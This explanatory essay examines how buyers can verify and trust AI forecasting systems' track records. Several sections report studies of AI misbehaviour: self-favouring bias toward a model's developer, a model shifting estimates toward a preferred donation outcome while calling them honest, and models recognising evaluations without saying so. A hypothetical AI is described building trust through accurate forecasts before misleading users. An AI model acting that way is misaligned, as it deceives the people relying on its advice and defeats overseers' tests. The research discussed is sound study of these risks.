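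Engineers have written software that keeps the order fixed, but it slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version cut the words a server could produce per second by about 61%, and a later one by about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every request in its batch by 56%. The results may still not be perfectly repeatable, since *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the repeatable modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang.

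Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by tolerating small differences. If the auditor uses the same random seed as the developer, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the auditor checks whether the rest are near misses. The method detected heavy quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, and it doesn't slow the developer's server. But the auditor needs the weights, which a company with a secret model will share only under strict conditions, if at all. The auditor also needs the saved search results, because the web will have changed.

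*Attestation* lets a buyer check the system without seeing the weights. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the server's operator can't normally read or alter. The processor hashes the software and model as it loads them, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The buyer compares the signed hashes with those in the forecasting record. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs a benchmark this way, so users can later confirm that they are using the model that was tested.

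The slowdown from attestation is now small enough for everyday use. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured it at 4 to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced it to 1 to 3% on the newer B200, although it was 30 to 40% with standard settings.

Buyers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone inserts a device between a server's memory and its socket to extract secrets. A developer that keeps the server in its own office would have the opportunity and a motive to do this, so an independent data centre is a better place for the server. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If the forecasting program sends its questions to another company's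 model, the buyer can confirm which version the program requested, but not which one replied.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer commits to its model's weights, then produces a mathematical proof that those weights give a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without learning the weights.

Producing such proofs still takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested the zkLLM system on one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving the calculation took about 250 to 340 times as long as doing it. They also list a much faster result from the startup Attestable, which proves 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer would take about three minutes to prove. According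 to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable hadn't said by mid-August which proof system it used, so outsiders couldn't check whether its proofs could be forged.

Attestable's figure is for a text of 16,000 tokens. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cited 212 sources, which would exceed that length even at 100 tokens each. A forecaster also typically calls its model many times, so a buyer would need linked proofs for every step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies efficient linking as a problem that still needs research.

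Other methods take less computation than a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the developer commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only some of them for checking. The guarantee is weaker because most of the calculation goes unchecked. A developer could also commit to the calculation behind every forecast but produce full proofs only for the forecasts that an auditor picks at random.

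Zero-knowledge proofs also have weaknesses. Xia and colleagues note that a company could choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and its proofs would still be valid. This matters less for a forecasting record if the same weights produced it. More seriously, zkLLM relies on BLS12-381, the elliptic curve that drand uses and that Valsorda suspects is weak. If he is right, someone might be able to forge the proofs. Hash-based proofs would avoid that problem, but Xia and colleagues found no publicly available system of this kind that can handle a whole large language model.

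None of these methods shows that a forecast was good. A system that answers 50% to every question could provide a signed version number, a perfect rerun, an attestation and a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's version of the technology, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

### Testing a new model on old questions

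Better identification creates a problem for honest developers, because a record tied to one exact model ends when the developer replaces that model. The new system has no record, but the developer can test it on thousands of settled questions and will be tempted to publish the score as a continuation of the old record.

The new model may have learned the answers in training, and even a vague memory of them helps a lot. Suppose that without any leaked information, its forecast for an event that didn't happen would be 60%, for a Brier score of 0.36. If something it read in training moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 30%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, as Zhang and Stadie show, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies its Brier score by (1 − w)². Leakage therefore helps most on questions with surprising outcomes, which also best distinguish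 a good forecaster from an average one.

Using only questions from after the model's stated training cutoff reduces the problem, but the stated date may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, its reply was that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit, but Paleka and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question.

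Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't identify which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes software that splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and allows only those it can trace to before the date.

Search can leak answers even if every page it returns has the correct date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic began there. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine's ranking reflects users' current interest in the institute. A forecaster asked to estimate the risk of a pandemic as if it were 2018 would get a strong hint from these results.

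The old questions may be unrepresentative. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in one set, generated from later news reports, were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

Backtests can still be useful with a suitable comparison. Zhang and Stadie use a second model whose training ended before any of the questions settled. Suppose the new model's Brier score is 0.03 better on questions from before its own cutoff than on later ones, and the second model's score is 0.01 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The earlier questions were presumably a little easier, so the estimated effect of leakage is the remaining 0.02. This assumes that, without leakage, the difference would have been the same for both models.

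Zhang and Stadie tested leading models with their methods and found one clear sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage in five others that the usual before-and-after check would have flagged as suspicious, though their tests could have missed small effects. Leakage may therefore be modest in many models that can't search the web. A developer can reasonably use backtests to decide which new version to release, but it should publish those scores separately from its live record.

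### Carrying a record over to a new version

It is safer to run the old and new versions side by side for a few months on questions that have not yet been resolved, so that neither has access to the answers. Because both versions forecast the same questions on the same day, the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty. Establishing a small improvement will still take a long time, even if the two sets of forecasts are similar enough to reduce the noise in the difference between their scores.

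The developer has to plan the comparison before the old model becomes unavailable. If the developer rents the model, the provider may withdraw it at short notice, so the comparison should start as soon as the new version is available. The new model may do better partly because its training data covers more recent events. This advantage benefits customers, but it will shrink as the model ages.

Buyers could also give some credit to the developer's method. A company that has released five good forecasters probably has a sound way of building and testing them, so its sixth is more likely to be good than a newcomer's first. Buyers would have to base that credit on every version the company released, including the failures.

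A buyer can combine the two kinds of evidence with a weighted average:

estimated edge = w × new version's measured edge + (1 − w) × average edge of past versions

w = V / (V + S²)

Here V is the variance of the past versions' true edges, and S is the standard error of the new version's measured edge. Suppose the past versions had an average edge of +0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the new version has a measured edge of −0.01 after 50 questions. With the typical noise from earlier, S is about 0.021 and w is 0.18, so the estimate is about +0.010. If the measured edge is still −0.01 after 350 questions, w rises to 0.61 and the estimate falls to about zero. The developer's good record with past versions raises the estimate at first, but the new version's poor results gradually outweigh it.

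The argument for crediting the method is weaker if most of the skill came from a rented model. Any competitor can rent the same model, and the developer loses that skill if it switches to another provider. To separate the two contributions, the developer could enter a plain bot in the same tournament, using the same model with basic instructions and search. If the full system has an edge of +0.015 and the plain bot has +0.012, the developer's own work added only 0.003, the part most likely to carry over to its next model.

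## How far past accuracy justifies trust in the next piece of advice

Even a fully checked track record supports trust in the next answer only as far as the new question resembles the scored ones. The system's skill is likely to carry over to questions with similar topics and time spans. If the stakes and incentives are also similar, the system, or the company behind it, is likely to use that skill honestly.

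Suppose that, across many systems, edges on two kinds of question vary by similar amounts and have a correlation of r. A system whose edge is 0.02 above average on the first kind should then have an edge about r × 0.02 above average on the second. That is 0.016 if r is 0.8 and 0.004 if r is 0.2. A tournament could measure r between election and interest-rate questions within a year or two. Nobody can yet measure it between three-month and ten-year questions, because there aren't enough settled ten-year forecasts.

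### A three-month record and a ten-year decision

A hypothetical manufacturer is deciding whether to build a factory in a country that has promised it a tax exemption until 2036. The manufacturer's advisory system has answered 800 political questions, each settled within three months, with an edge of +0.02 over market prices. The system recommends building because it estimates a 75% chance that the exemption will last the full ten years.

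The record is a good reason to believe the system about whether parliament will pass this spring's budget. It is a much weaker reason to believe the 75%. Ten years contain 40 three-month periods, and if the risk of repeal in each is h, the exemption survives with probability

(1 − h)^40

A risk of 0.7% per period gives just over 75%, while a risk of 1.5% gives about 55%. The company might well build at 75% but not at 55%. On three-month questions, though, the two estimates get almost the same Brier score. By the sample-size formula used earlier for edges, it would take about 5,700 independent questions to show that 1.5% was right and 0.7% wrong. A system could therefore have an excellent short-term record and still make an error that ruins its long-term advice.

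People's skill at long-range forecasting seems to depend on the subject. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

Besides a probability, the company needs to know what it would lose if the exemption ended, whether it could lease a site instead, and how much profit it would give up to avoid closing a factory in a poor town. None of the 800 questions tested any of that. The company could get more use out of the record by splitting the decision. It could lease a small site now and expand if the exemption survives the next election, asking for a new forecast shortly before each step. This may cost more than building at once, but each step would depend on the kind of forecast the system has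 made well before.

### Consistency as an early sign of quality

A buyer can check today whether a ten-year forecast contradicts the system's other forecasts, even though it's too early to know whether the forecast is right. Suppose the system forecasts a 40% chance that the opposition will win the next election and a 50% chance that it will repeal the exemption if it wins. The chance of both must then be 20%. If the system's separate forecast for both is 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

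*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on settled questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

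| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, counting those from a second way of measuring contradictions, so some of it is probably luck. Better models also tend to do better at everything. But the same forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best consistency checks seem to add information.

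A developer could easily game these checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules. It became more consistent on those rules but didn't reliably improve on the others or become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028. Researchers can use these checks now, but developers can also train on them, so a buyer would do better to write new checks about the decision at hand.

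Passing these consistency checks is only weak reassurance. In the factory example, a risk of 0.7% per quarter and a 75% chance of lasting ten years are consistent, but may both be wrong. Failing a check is more informative, because if the system gave a risk of 0.7% for a typical quarter and a 55% chance of lasting the decade, the company would know that it couldn't rely on both.

### When a reputation is worth spending

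A skilled adviser may also decide to mislead a client. Suppose an adviser earns a profit of v in each period as long as clients consider it honest. It values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is below 1. If it deceives a client and loses its reputation, it gives up

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

Deception is profitable if the gain from it is larger than the value of the adviser's reputation. That value is 19 periods' earnings when the discount factor δ is 0.95, but only four when δ is 0.8. The discount factor reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that the business won't last, so a firm that is running out of money has less to lose. An adviser in its last period has no future earnings to protect, so it can give up its whole reputation for the gain from one lie.

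Suppose the company behind the factory advice makes $2 million a year from honest forecasts. At δ = 0.95, its reputation is worth $38 million. If its owner also has a stake in the construction firm and would make $50 million from the factory, they would gain more from a false 75% forecast than the forecasting business is worth. The 800 accurate forecasts don't rule out such a lie, because the owner had nothing to gain from lying in them.

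This calculation assumes that clients find out at once, which they probably wouldn't. If the exemption ends in 2033, the adviser can truthfully say that it always gave a 25% chance of that. Suppose clients discover the deception with probability c, and only after k more years of business as usual. The expected loss is then

c × δ^(k+1) × v/(1 − δ)

With a one in four chance of discovery after ten years, the loss falls from 19 years' profit to less than three. A reputation therefore protects clients least when the advice is long-range. Developers may have other reasons to be honest, such as conscience, fear of lawsuits or the effect on their other products, but a buyer can't infer those from a forecasting record.

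Advice can also favour the model's developer without anyone intending to deceive. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company, and asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

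In another test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a duller one that paid more, and asked only for relevant research papers. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A user who checked the citation would find a real paper with a reasonable summary, but would have no way of knowing that the employer's name affected how likely Claude was to cite it.

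Betley and colleagues stress that the biases are often small, and that they developed most of the tests on Claude, which makes comparisons between companies unfair. But even a large bias on questions about AI companies would barely affect an average over hundreds of questions about elections and weather.

### Systems with aims of their own

The same problem would arise if a capable AI system had aims of its own, even if its developer were honest. Because people give more influence to advisers with good records, a system that wanted influence would have a reason to forecast accurately until misleading someone served its aims better. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest system's. The reputation formula is little help here because nobody knows what such a system would value or how patient it would be.

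Current evidence shows something milder. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, but added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it was on the other. Most models' estimates moved towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised down step by step to 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

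*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that all five leading models tested gave donation advice in line with their own preferences, without being told to act on them. When the models carried out complex tasks themselves, the same preferences made no detectable difference to performance. Neither finding shows a model building up trust in order to abuse it later, but together they suggest that a test of how well a system performs tasks can miss a bias in its advice.

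### Deposits, second opinions and high-stakes cases

One protection is to make the developer put money at risk. Suppose it pays the client S times the Brier score of its forecast. If it believes the probability is q but states q + x, its expected payment rises by Sx², as the earlier derivation of the Brier score implies. If its outside interest earns it g times x for the exaggeration, its net gain is

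gx − Sx²

which is largest when x = g/(2S). A developer that gains $10,000 for each percentage point (so g is $1 million), with S set at $10 million, would do best to exaggerate by five points. Limiting it to one point would take an S of $50 million. Small lies always pay, because the penalty for them shrinks faster than the gain. For the tax exemption, somebody would also have to lock the money away until 2036.

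A second opinion is much easier to get. Someone thinking of buying Anthropic shares can ask another company's model, and the differences that Betley and colleagues found suggest this is worth doing. However, many products run on the same few models, and different models learn from much of the same text. If five advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five are only as useful as about 1.7 independent advisers. Advisers can also share an interest, since every large AI company would probably prefer investors to believe there is no AI bubble. Comparing answers about Anthropic with answers about OpenAI can't reveal a bias that affects both equally.

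For political questions, Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests that groups with different political affiliations could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Agreement between these systems would be much better evidence than agreement between products from one industry, because their owners want different answers.

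Buyers can also look for records that include high-stakes cases. If an adviser once gave a client an unwelcome answer that cost the adviser $5 million, the buyer learns that it valued its honesty at more than that, at least at the time. This is only weak evidence of how it would act with $50 million at stake. Such cases are also few, and with 30 of them and the typical noise from earlier, a record can reliably show only an edge of about 0.07 or more. The high-stakes score is still worth publishing separately, since the overall average could hide a large failure there.

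### Behaving differently when someone keeps score

Developers improve their systems on the questions that are scored. This is useful if it makes the system better at forecasting in general, but the score may also improve for other reasons. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a forecasting model can earn rewards in training without learning to reason properly, because bad reasoning still has a good chance of reaching the right yes-or-no answer. A model trained on three-month political questions could learn that governments usually survive and laws usually stay in force, which is a good rule over three months but a dangerous one to apply to a ten-year investment.

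Developers can give tournament questions special treatment, as described earlier, but a model could also recognise such questions on its own. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility is different from concluding that it's true, and this wasn't a forecasting test. But tournament questions have dates and detailed settlement rules, so they must be among the easiest tests to recognise.

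A model may also notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. Betley and colleagues partly answer this for their donation test, where adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average. If that holds more widely, systems will look less biased in tests than they are in use.

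A model's answers can differ between tests and real use even when it does not detect that it is being tested. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed with ChatGPT-5.5 how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Someone who had tested it only with direct questions would have greatly overestimated how much it would advise people to donate.

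A record from real use narrows this gap. The developer would log every forecast it gives to customers, and a random sample would be scored later, so neither the developer nor the system could know in advance which answers deserved extra care. The scored questions would also come from customers, with the vague wording and missing details that tournament organisers remove. Such questions are harder to settle, and private advice brings the problems of consent and missing outcomes described earlier. Even so, a few hundred forecasts from willing business customers would be a useful comparison with the tournament score. If the system's edge is +0.02 in tournaments and zero for customers, buyers should rely on the customer figure.

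### Whether to build records early

Track records take years to build, which is a reason to start before governments and companies depend on AI advice for their largest decisions. Finnveden adds a political argument for starting early. People who expect a new method to support their beliefs have a reason to back it, but they may oppose it if they first learn that it contradicts them. Rival parties may therefore be easier to persuade to accept a way of testing AI advice now, while neither knows which of them the answers will favour. Finnveden also thinks a long record on important real questions would help people judge which systems deserve trust.

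Finnveden credits many of his ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, who discussed AI advice to governments on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Shulman argues that officials have wide discretion today because nobody can show what good judgement would have recommended. If AI advisers proved their reliability in public, ignoring them could become as hard to excuse as falsifying accounts. He imagines how such advice might have changed governments' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

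A party that accepts a test in 2026 can still reject it in 2030 if the answers are inconvenient, and it could point out that developers have replaced the tested model several times since. Early trust may also go to the wrong system. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a mediocre tool could win users early and keep them by recommending itself over better rivals. It also notes that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, so waiting might not help.

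The more fundamental objection is that accuracy in short-term forecasting is weak evidence of good advice about strategy or values. Forethought itself distinguishes forecasting, which can eventually be checked against outcomes, from conceptual research, where it is hard to tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. It puts very long-range forecasts closer to conceptual research, because the answers exist but nobody can learn them in time.

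*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. By the study's estimate, one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Two advisers could therefore have nearly the same record in 2030 and still disagree by a factor of more than 100 about the risk of catastrophe.

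Even a perfect forecasting record would not show whether advice about values is right. A forecaster might correctly tell a government that a new technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and will otherwise make everyone 10% richer. Whether to accept that risk depends on what people care about, and no later event can settle it.

This is a reason to choose the questions carefully but not to delay, since the main work is keeping the log, and time lost by waiting can't be recovered. A health ministry that expects to use AI advice in 2030 could start now by asking several systems how each of its reforms will affect waiting times after one, two and four years. The ministry would learn more from this about the advice it will eventually need than from another thousand questions about elections. Forethought's reliability tracking for public figures could do the same for the ministry's human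 advisers, which would allow a fair comparison with the AI systems.

### How people respond to accuracy

A good record helps only if people rely more on systems that deserve more trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed questions with AI advisers over repeated conversations. Those who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how helpful the adviser had been. Those who didn't were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong every time as by one that had always been right. Most everyday advice comes without the correct answer, so people are unlikely to discover that an adviser is bad by using it. A published record could supply that feedback, although the experiments tested feedback on people's own answers, which is probably more vivid than a table of scores.

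People also struggle to spot the bad answers from a generally good system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials and people overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But correct advice was three times as common, so they rejected more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Their final decisions were therefore right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed with the AI. More detailed displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more often but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

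People can call an adviser trustworthy without relying on it. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor measure of whether records affect decisions.

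In experiments, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it, and that the effect of the stated figure could change once people had seen how the model performed. A developer that advertises 90% accuracy may therefore lose the benefit of that figure with a customer whose first few forecasts go badly, even if the figure is true.

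People can lose a lot of trust in an adviser when they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students would do, and let them tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model make forecasts chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it did, even though it was more accurate than the people. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol (2017) found that after bad advice, people's use of a computer's advice fell more than their use of a person's. These studies used simple statistical tools, and people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that apologises and explains itself.

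One wrong forecast should rarely change a buyer's mind about a long record. Suppose a system has an average edge of +0.02 over 350 questions. It then gives 95% to an event that the market puts at 80%, and the event doesn't happen. Its edge on that question is −0.26, but its average falls only to about +0.019. Proof that the developer had secretly deleted a single forecast would be much more serious, because the buyer would then have to doubt the other 350.
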